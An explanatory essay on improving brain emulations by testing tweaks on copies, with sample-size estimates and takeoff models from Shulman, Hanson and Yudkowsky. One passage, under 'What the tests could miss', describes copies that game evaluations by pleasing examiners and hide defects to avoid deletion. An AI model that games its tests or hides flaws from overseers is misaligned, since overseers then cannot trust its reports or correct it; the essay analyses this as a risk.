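Genetics contributes most to this route, since the genome is the starting point and the team could use the lists of variants to choose what to edit. But the team would need to know which variants are causal, and geneticists don't know this for most of the associated regions. A small error in the model could also outweigh the gain from a variant worth a third of an IQ point. The team could check the model by simulating ordinary genomes and comparing the results with real people, although each check would mean raising another simulated child.

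### Adjusting the adult emulation

The remaining approach is to change the finished emulation. An engineer who understood the brain well enough could work out which adjustments would help, and genetics would give clues about where to look. Goriounova and Mansvelder report that genes linked to intelligence are especially active in pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex. They also cite an analysis in which those genes overlapped with the targets of two drugs, one that blocks a type of calcium channel and one that inhibits potassium channels.

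Such clues are too incomplete to serve as instructions for changing an emulation. For example, an engineer might learn that an allele near a calcium-channel gene goes with slightly higher scores, but would still need to know whether it makes the channel more or less active, in which cells, and at what age this matters.

The emulation must also represent whatever the genetic variant affects. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum distinguishes an emulation based on a wiring diagram from one that includes neurochemical detail. An emulation based on a wiring diagram might run well, but if a variant alters a calcium channel, the emulation would have no corresponding part to adjust.

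An engineer who understood the brain would not be limited to what genes can do. Sotala discusses adding new mental modules, such as one that perceives the structure of computer code as directly as the visual system perceives colour. No human allele does anything like that, so genetic studies can neither support the idea nor rule it out.

### Trying changes on copies

If nobody understands the brain that well, a team could still try changes on copies of the emulation and keep the ones that work, as in the trial-and-error search over uploads.

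Suppose a tweak raises ability by 0.02 SDs, or 0.3 IQ points. The team gives it to one group of copies, leaves another group unchanged, and tests both. The number of runs needed in each group is:

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the improvement and *σ* is the SD of the scores within a group. The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Identical copies do not differ in ability, so their scores vary only because of random error in the test. If that error has an SD of 0.5, each group needs about 9,800 runs.

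A trial on ordinary people would need a sample five times as large, because people also differ from one another with an SD of 1, which raises the total variance from 0.25 to 1.25.

| Improvement | Runs per group, identical copies | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD (1.5 IQ points) | 390 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 SD (0.75 points) | 1,600 | 7,800 |
| 0.02 SD (0.3 points) | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 0.005 SD (0.075 points) | 157,000 | 785,000 |

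The team would have to vary the questions or let chance affect the simulated neurons. Otherwise, all the copies in a group would give the same answers, and 9,800 runs would provide no more information than one. The result would also apply only to the person the team copied, whereas a genetic study estimates an average effect across many people.

Most tweaks would not work. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 tweaks each add 0.02 SDs and the rest do nothing. The first round of tests would detect about eight of the ten, but about 25 useless tweaks would also appear to help. Testing these 33 again would leave about six real improvements and perhaps one useless tweak. If the effects add up, the gain is about 2 IQ points.

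The first round takes about 9.8 million runs. If each test lasts an hour and the team can run 10,000 copies at once at ten times human speed, the round would take about four days. Testing tweaks in combination would be quicker. If each copy received a random 20 of the 1,000 tweaks, about 250,000 runs would be enough, because each run would provide evidence about 20 tweaks. This is like a genome-wide association study in which researchers assign the variants at random, so family background can't distort the results.

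Reaching 3 SDs would take 150 successful tweaks. At six successes per 1,000 candidates, the team would have to test about 25,000 candidates. If genetic clues raised the share of helpful candidates from 1% to 10%, the team would need to test only about a tenth as many.

Testing on copies also avoids much of the extrapolation problem in genome editing. The team can add each successful tweak to the emulation before testing the next, so it never has to assume that 150 effects will add up. The Illinois maize breeders worked the same way, but each of their steps took a growing season. Directly searching for tweaks that interfere with each other would take many more runs. Detecting an interaction of 0.02 SDs between two tweaks takes about 78,000 runs, four times as many as testing one tweak, and 1,000 tweaks form almost 500,000 pairs.

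Computing power may be the tightest limit. Sotala cites an estimate that emulating one brain at normal speed would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. Running 10,000 copies at ten times normal speed would take at least 10²³ operations per second, roughly what 100 million current AI chips could do. At the high end of the estimate, it would take ten million times more.

### What the tests could miss

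An hour-long test can measure quick reasoning, but not whether someone can solve a problem that takes a year. If each run required a month of learning, the first round would take about eight years instead of four days. A team in a hurry would be tempted to rely on short tests, and would end up with emulations that do well on those tests but not necessarily on longer problems.

Sotala acknowledges that modifications could cause unseen long-term problems, and suggests testing the copies intensively over long periods. Such testing is expensive when the problems are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 1,000 will break down within ten subjective years, a team would have to run about 3,000 copies for that long and see no breakdowns. At ten times normal speed, this would take a year, and the team would have to repeat it after any major change.

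A tweak could also change what the emulation wants. Sotala gives the example of an upload that removes its grief over dead friends by giving itself the delusion that they are alive. Afterwards, it might not want to be cured. Subtler changes might be harder to notice. For example, a tweak that makes a copy more eager to please the examiners would raise its scores without making it cleverer. And if copies know that the team deletes those that fail, they have a strong reason to hide their defects.

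One proposed safeguard is to prove mathematically that a change does not alter the mind's goals. That might be possible for software with explicitly written goals. Nobody has such a description of a human being's goals, so for an emulation the team would probably have to rely on tests.

David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that a system that duplicates a person's internal computational structure would also duplicate that person's consciousness. If he is right, the copies used in the trials would be people who could suffer. If one tweak in 100 caused severe distress, full trials of 1,000 tweaks would inflict it on 98,000 copies. A team could avoid most of this by trying each tweak on a few copies first and stopping at the first sign of distress.

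Whether deletion is itself a harm is harder to settle. When a healthy copy is deleted after an hour, the original person still exists and an hour of memories is lost, which is perhaps closer to amnesia than to death. That comparison is much less convincing for a copy that has lived for ten years in a safety trial. The volunteer could agree to the experiments beforehand, but her copies might change their minds once they faced deletion themselves.

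### Limits an emulation escapes

The brain uses 20% or more of the body's energy, according to Goriounova and Mansvelder. It also has to fit inside a skull, and a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. An emulation has none of these limits, so it could benefit from any alleles that stayed uncommon because of them. But genetic studies do not show which alleles those are.

The most obvious use of this freedom would be to add neurons. If the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence were entirely causal, increasing brain volume by one SD would add 3.6 IQ points. One SD is roughly a tenth of average volume, so doubling the volume would add about 36 points if the relationship stayed linear. That is probably an overestimate. The cortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, compared with 19 to 23 billion in humans, so more neurons alone are not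 enough for greater intelligence. The new neurons would also have to connect usefully with the existing ones.

An emulation could escape fatigue more easily. Sotala describes Carl Shulman's idea of saving a copy of an emulation while it is rested and motivated, and returning to that copy whenever the current one tires. This would improve the emulation's work without making it more intelligent, and would require no understanding of the brain.

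Chalmers expects enhanced biological brains to run into limits on speed and limits set by the brain's architecture. Emulation removes the limits on speed, but a faithful copy keeps the architectural ones, including whatever restricts how many things a person can hold in mind at once, until somebody finds out how to change them.

### Is emulation an extendible method?

Chalmers asks whether the first method of producing human-level AI will be "extendible", meaning easy to improve in ways that produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary software usually is, but he says human reproduction is not obviously extendible, since having better sex does not make the resulting children more intelligent. He thinks brain emulation has the same weakness, because beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately produces a closer copy without making the emulation more intelligent.

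He still expects emulation to lead to greater-than-human intelligence, with help from some other method. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might invent a better kind of AI. People might learn to modify emulations, or use them to discover how thinking works and then build something new. Modifying emulations is the only one of these routes that produces an enhanced emulation, and the only one for which the genetics of intelligence might matter.

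Chalmers answered critics of the argument in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had objected that designing a mind cleverer than ours requires complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force first and understand it later, once they could easily experiment on the emulation. This is plausible, since an emulation, unlike a living brain, could be reset and run again with one thing changed. It assumes that the experiments would be affordable and that society would allow them.

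Another AI researcher, Drew McDermott, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that "small finite extendibility is enough" for this step of the argument, which only has to get from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human. A single successful tweak to an emulation of the cleverest person alive would meet that standard, even if it added only a third of an IQ point. Showing that emulation is extendible in this sense is therefore almost no evidence of how far anyone could extend it.

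Chalmers also considers whether human minds are at a local maximum, with no easy path to more intelligent ones. He finds this implausible, and for genomes the genetic evidence supports him. Even brilliant people lack many favourable alleles, so small improvements to their genomes should exist. But an adult brain could be at a local maximum even if its genome is not. As the brain grew and learned, its parts adjusted to one another, including to the ion channels and connections its alleles produced. Changing one of these in an adult might disrupt the rest, even if the same change would have helped before birth. Genetic data on living people can't rule this out, because the people studied have had the same alleles since conception.

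### How far emulation had come by late 2026

All four routes depend on software that can run a human brain, and nobody had such software by late 2026. By 2025, researchers had fully mapped adult fruit-fly brains, which have about 140,000 neurons each. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

A wiring diagram is also not enough by itself to emulate a brain. Biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but it did not give them a working copy of the worm. Mandelbaum argues that an emulation that had to match a brain molecule for molecule would require far too much information to be feasible in the next few decades. If wiring and a few properties of each cell are enough, the task is still enormous but looks more like an engineering problem.

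Mandelbaum cites Anders Sandberg's 2014 estimate of a 50% chance that brain emulation will arrive by 2064. Chalmers was more cautious. He thought it more likely than not that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100, and allowed another century for any important details still missing.

If emulation is a long way off, scanning genetically enhanced adults would be more competitive, because they could grow up before the technology was ready. A child born in 2040 would be 24 by Sandberg's date of 2064.

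## Estimating what smarter emulations would change in a takeoff forecast

A takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence rises from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last days or decades. Smarter emulations should shorten it, because they would get more research done in the same time. But in a simple model, a one-time gain in intelligence has the same effect as buying more computers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each discovery helps with the next.

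### Shulman's model

Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post, imagines a project that has just made emulations cheap enough to replace skilled workers. Until then, a few thousand human researchers had been improving the software. Now the project can run another copy of one of its engineers for less than it would pay a new recruit, so the size of its workforce depends only on how much hardware it has. Shulman describes the project with three quantities:

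- *s*, the stock of knowledge, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulations.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware.
- *e* is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Knowledge then grows at a rate equal to the number of researchers at work:

*ds*/*dt* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Efficiency depends on *s* because the emulated researchers use what they learn to reduce the computing power each emulation needs. The same hardware can then run more researchers, who together learn faster.

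Shulman thought a government could give such a project a large fraction of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. He argued that diminishing returns might cancel out each improvement if the project had little hardware, but that positive feedback would cause an intelligence explosion if it had a lot.

The equation only partly supports Shulman. As long as *h* is fixed, with ten times as much hardware the project reaches every stage in a tenth of the time, whatever the form of *e*(*s*), but it still goes through the same stages, so if progress was going to fade away, it still will. A tenfold speed-up would be dramatic in itself, and may be all he meant. Hardware could change the pattern of growth only if the project kept adding more as it learned, for example by buying it with money its emulations earned.

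### Hanson's objections

Hanson answered Shulman in the same online exchange, which was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, was Hanson's main opponent.

Hanson expected researchers to find the easy improvements first. They might quickly make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run, but further gains would soon become hard to find and would come mostly from many small improvements. In Shulman's terms, *e*(*s*) would rise steeply and then flatten.

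Hanson also denied that the leading project could easily get far ahead of its rivals. He argued that selling emulations would make it rich, but anyone with money can pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader could use its own emulations as researchers at cost, while others had to pay the market price. Hanson called this a mistake about opportunity cost, because every emulation that does research in-house is one the project can't rent out. Shulman countered that if only one firm knows how to make cheap emulations, it gets far more research for each dollar than a rival that has to hire people. The economist James Miller pointed out that the rival could still borrow the money it needed if lenders expected it to make a profit eventually.

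Shulman's point seems right while the design stays secret, but Hanson thought it would not stay secret for long. He expected many leaks and found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The argument over secrecy bears more on who would gain power than on how fast the whole field would advance. If the design leaked, more firms would run emulated researchers, and total research could grow faster. Hanson expected emulations to move the whole economy to much faster growth. His claim that easy gains run out is the one that matters for whether growth explodes. He made a related argument in *The Age of Em* that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance (quoted on Muehlhauser's website).

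Yudkowsky also objected that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more biological detail than it needed, so much of the gain would come from leaving things out. This is a good answer because engineers removing unnecessary detail only have to check that the emulation still behaves as it did before, which is easier than finding a change that improves its thinking.

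### Adding a quality multiplier

Shulman's equation counts researchers but not how good they are. A multiplier *m* can represent quality:

*ds*/*dt* = *m* × *h* × *e*(*s*)

If enhanced emulations do twice as much research per year as the originals, *m* is 2. To see what this changes, suppose that *e*(*s*) = *s*^*k*. The exponent *k* measures how much knowledge improves efficiency. If *k* is 0.5, researchers must quadruple their knowledge to double efficiency. If *k* is 1, they only have to double it. The time needed to go from one level of knowledge, *s*₀, to a higher one, *s*₁, is:

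time = (1 / *mh*) × ∫ *s*^(−*k*) *ds*, from *s*₀ to *s*₁

Doubling *m* halves the time to reach any level of knowledge, since *m* appears only in front of the integral. The table gives times in years for a project that would double its knowledge in one year if it kept working at its initial rate.

| *k* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Thousandfold increase | Thousandfold increase if *m* = 2 |
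|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 61 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

When *k* is below 1, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the one before, and when it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with *k* at 1.5 the model predicts infinite knowledge after two years. In reality, physical limits or a shortage of ideas would stop growth before then. A higher *m* speeds up growth but doesn't change which of these patterns it follows. With *k* at 0.5, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last even if researchers were a million times as productive.

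Enhancement could change the pattern if smarter emulations kept finding ways to become smarter still, because the multiplier *m* would then grow with knowledge *s*. If *m* = *s*^*j*, the equation becomes *ds*/*dt* = *h* × *s*^(*j* + *k*), and growth explodes if *j* + *k* is more than 1. If *k* were 0.8, a project's growth rate would fall over time without enhancement, but would rise if *j* were 0.3.

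A list of favourable gene variants is a poor source of this kind of feedback because it contains a fixed number of improvements. Smarter emulations might work through the list faster, but *m* stops rising once the project has used them all. Testing changes on copies is more promising, because smarter emulations might think of better changes to test. But Hanson's point about easy gains applies here too, and nobody has measured *j*.

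### Quality compared with speed and copying

In the equation, doubling the researchers' quality, speed or number has the same effect. In practice, increasing their number probably helps least, because people working in parallel often duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with a 1999 chess game that world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, which chose its moves by majority vote, typically with about 5,000 voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team played much better than its strongest member could have alone, but thousands of extra brains did not make up for the difference in skill. The comparison is imperfect because Kasparov could read his opponents'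 online discussions, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and because most of the voters were not experts, whereas a project would copy its best researchers.

Suppose that the output of a group of copies grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred copies would then do ten times as much as one, and matching an enhancement that doubled *m* would take four times as many copies. Running a mind ten times as fast needs about as much hardware as running ten copies at normal speed, but would produce ten times as much research instead of about three times as much.

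Speed helps researchers less when they have to wait for equipment or experiments. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little because they would still be waiting for telescope time, whereas mathematicians are limited mainly by their own thinking. He suspects that thinking is the usual limit, since most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. An emulated chemist running at a thousand times human speed would still have to wait for chemical reactions to run at their normal speed.

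Emulations could also work better on average, without becoming more intelligent, if they always restarted from a rested copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but describes it as a one-time gain. He thinks educational experiments on copies and trial changes to their software could matter more because their improvements would accumulate.

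Treating quality as a multiplier may underestimate its value when a problem is too hard for the original mind. If no number of copies could ever solve the problem, an enhanced emulation that solved it would be worth more than any increase in speed or in the number of copies.

### What an extra standard deviation might be worth

To estimate *m*, a forecaster needs to know how much more research people do as their ability increases. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews 50 years of research on children who did exceptionally well on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by the age of 13. It covers more than 2,300 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, all in the top 1% for ability. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or obtained a patent. The findings were similar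 among people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering.

They also give results for two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Nearly all had estimated IQs of 160 or more, at least four SDs above average.

| Group | People | Earned a doctorate | Obtained a patent |
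|---|---|---|---|
| Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth | 320 | 44% | 15% |
| Duke University's Talent Identification Program | 259 | 37% | 9% |
| General population | | Under 2% | 1% |

Four SDs of ability correspond to a ninefold to fifteenfold difference in the chance of obtaining a patent. If each SD multiplies that chance by the same factor, the factor is the fourth root of 9 to 15, or about 1.7 to 2. On this rough estimate, a researcher one SD more able than another would do up to twice as much research.

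There are several reasons to think the true effect of ability is smaller. Children who enter talent searches probably tend to have ambitious parents and good schools, and Lubinski and Benbow report that intensive educational programmes increase the chance of an exceptional career. Interests and motivation also matter. Some rewards are competitive, so a cleverer candidate may win a university post that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Raising everyone's ability by one SD would therefore not double the number of posts, and it might not double the amount of progress.

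However, the percentages don't measure how much each person achieved. One participant with 43 patents counts the same as someone with one. The type of ability also matters, not only the level. Among 563 participants, mathematical and verbal scores at age 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in which of four creative fields they later succeeded in. Adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. An enhancement that improved only verbal reasoning might do little for a project that needed engineers.

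The next table therefore uses a cautious factor of 1.2 per SD as well as a generous factor of 2.

| Gain in ability | *m* at 1.2 per SD | *m* at 2 per SD |
|---|---|---|
| One successful tweak (0.3 IQ points) | 1.004 | 1.014 |
| Six successful tweaks (about 2 IQ points) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 3 SDs | 1.7 | 8 |
| 7 SDs | 3.6 | 128 |
| 30 SDs | 240 | 1 billion |

The small gains are equivalent to slightly more hardware. A gain of 3 SDs could be very valuable, though a project with enough hardware might get a similar benefit from speed. For 30 SDs, the estimates range from 240 to a billion, which is too wide to be useful. The data stop at around the level of the children in the table, so if the project started with a volunteer four SDs above average, even the estimate for 3 SDs would be an extrapolation.

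The first step is to choose the right volunteer. If a typical researcher is two SDs above average, copying someone 4.8 SDs above average would give an *m* of 1.7 to 7 without any change to the emulation. Shulman's 2008 scenario already includes this advantage, since he imagines a workforce equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns.

### The argument from human evolution

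Nobody can study people far above the human range of intelligence, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in how that range evolved. He argues that improving the brain through natural selection did not become much harder as the brain became more capable. *Australopithecus*, the earliest ancestor he considers, led to *Homo erectus* after about 3.2 million years, and *Homo erectus* led to *Homo sapiens* after about 1.8 million more. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer.

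A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Yudkowsky reasons that if better neural "algorithms" had brought sharply diminishing returns, evolution would have used them to do the same thinking with a smaller brain that needed less energy. Brains grew instead, which further suggests that additional thinking was still worth the energy.

His last point comes from population genetics. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear by chance. If improvements to the brain had become tiny, they should therefore have almost stopped spreading.

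Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that improves itself instead of being improved by natural selection. Selection applied fairly steady pressure and produced steady or slightly accelerating gains. The mind would apply more pressure as it became more capable, so its progress should speed up.

In Shulman's model, this argument does not quite establish an explosion. If ability rises in proportion to the total effort spent on improving it, and the rate of research rises in proportion to ability, then *k* is exactly 1 and progress doubles at regular intervals. For *k* to exceed 1, the gains must accelerate slightly. We can't tell from the fossil record whether gains are proportional or accelerating, because brain volume does not measure research output. Yudkowsky also accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which would explain some of the apparent acceleration.

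Critics question whether evolution was selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a reply by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that chimpanzees were not under selection for science, technology or passing on culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at these. On his account, human ancestors then improved quickly because selection had begun to favour these abilities. AI developers try to make their systems useful throughout development, so they should miss fewer easy improvements and see fewer sudden jumps.

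Ngo finds the reply plausible but far from conclusive. Developers can miss simple ideas too. For years, many AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Ngo also suggests that culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in learning can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates.

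In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope attributes the human leap to cultural transmission. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on, so each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered. If Pope is right, much of the leap was a one-time gain that emulations would inherit, since anyone scanned would already have language and an education.

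Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, because people share knowledge slowly through speech and have to educate every child from scratch. Emulations would remove part of this limit. A project could copy a trained physicist in minutes, but it could not easily combine her knowledge with a chemist's in a single mind.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about evolution, his argument gives little reason to expect enhanced emulations. It suggests that better minds than ours are possible and that a designer who understood minds might find them without enormous effort. But a team with a scanned brain might lack that understanding. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described emulations as modified humans whose brains would be hard to improve without superhuman intelligence. He thought Hanson's scenario was more of the same but faster, and he forecast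 an intelligence explosion only from AI that could redesign itself.

### AI arrived first

All of this assumes that emulated researchers do most of the research. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander judged that progress in machine learning had made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. By late 2026, AI systems not copied from brains were doing a growing share of AI research.

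If emulations arrived now, they would join a research effort that already included large numbers of AI agents. If they did a tenth of the research, doubling their quality would raise the total by only 10%. A company would run an emulation instead of an AI agent only if the emulation did more useful work on the same chips, and simulating a brain in detail takes a lot of computing power.

Enhanced emulations could have a large effect on takeoff if other advanced AI stopped improving, because of a government halt or technical limits, while emulation research continued. Shulman's model would then apply almost unchanged. But a government willing to halt AI development might well ban emulated AI researchers too, since they could resume the work. A halt would probably also slow emulation research, which uses AI to trace neurons in brain images.

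The other possibility is that advanced AI develops emulation. People might want it so they can live longer, keep up with machines or have researchers whose motives they understand better. But by then AI would already have made much of the progress forecasters once expected from emulations. An AI that understood the brain well enough to emulate and improve it would also have little use for a list of gene variants, except perhaps to check its conclusions.

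### Minds without genomes

Human genetics provides almost no evidence about how easily engineers could improve an AI that has no genome. For example, a genetic variant that alters a calcium channel has no counterpart in a neural network without calcium channels. Nor can we estimate how many improvements remain in an AI's design by counting the variants that affect human intelligence.

Human intelligence depends on thousands of small genetic effects, but this is weak evidence for Hanson's expectation that most improvements to emulation software would also be small. Natural selection tends to remove variants that do great harm and to spread very helpful ones until everyone has them, which leaves mostly small effects among common variants. Engineers' ideas have not been filtered this way, so some could still make a large difference.

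People with brains of similar size can differ greatly in what they accomplish, which suggests that an AI might also improve a lot without more computing power. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann's brain was not noticeably much larger than an average scientist's, yet he achieved far more. The lesson for AI would be the same whether he owed his ability to his genes, his education or luck.
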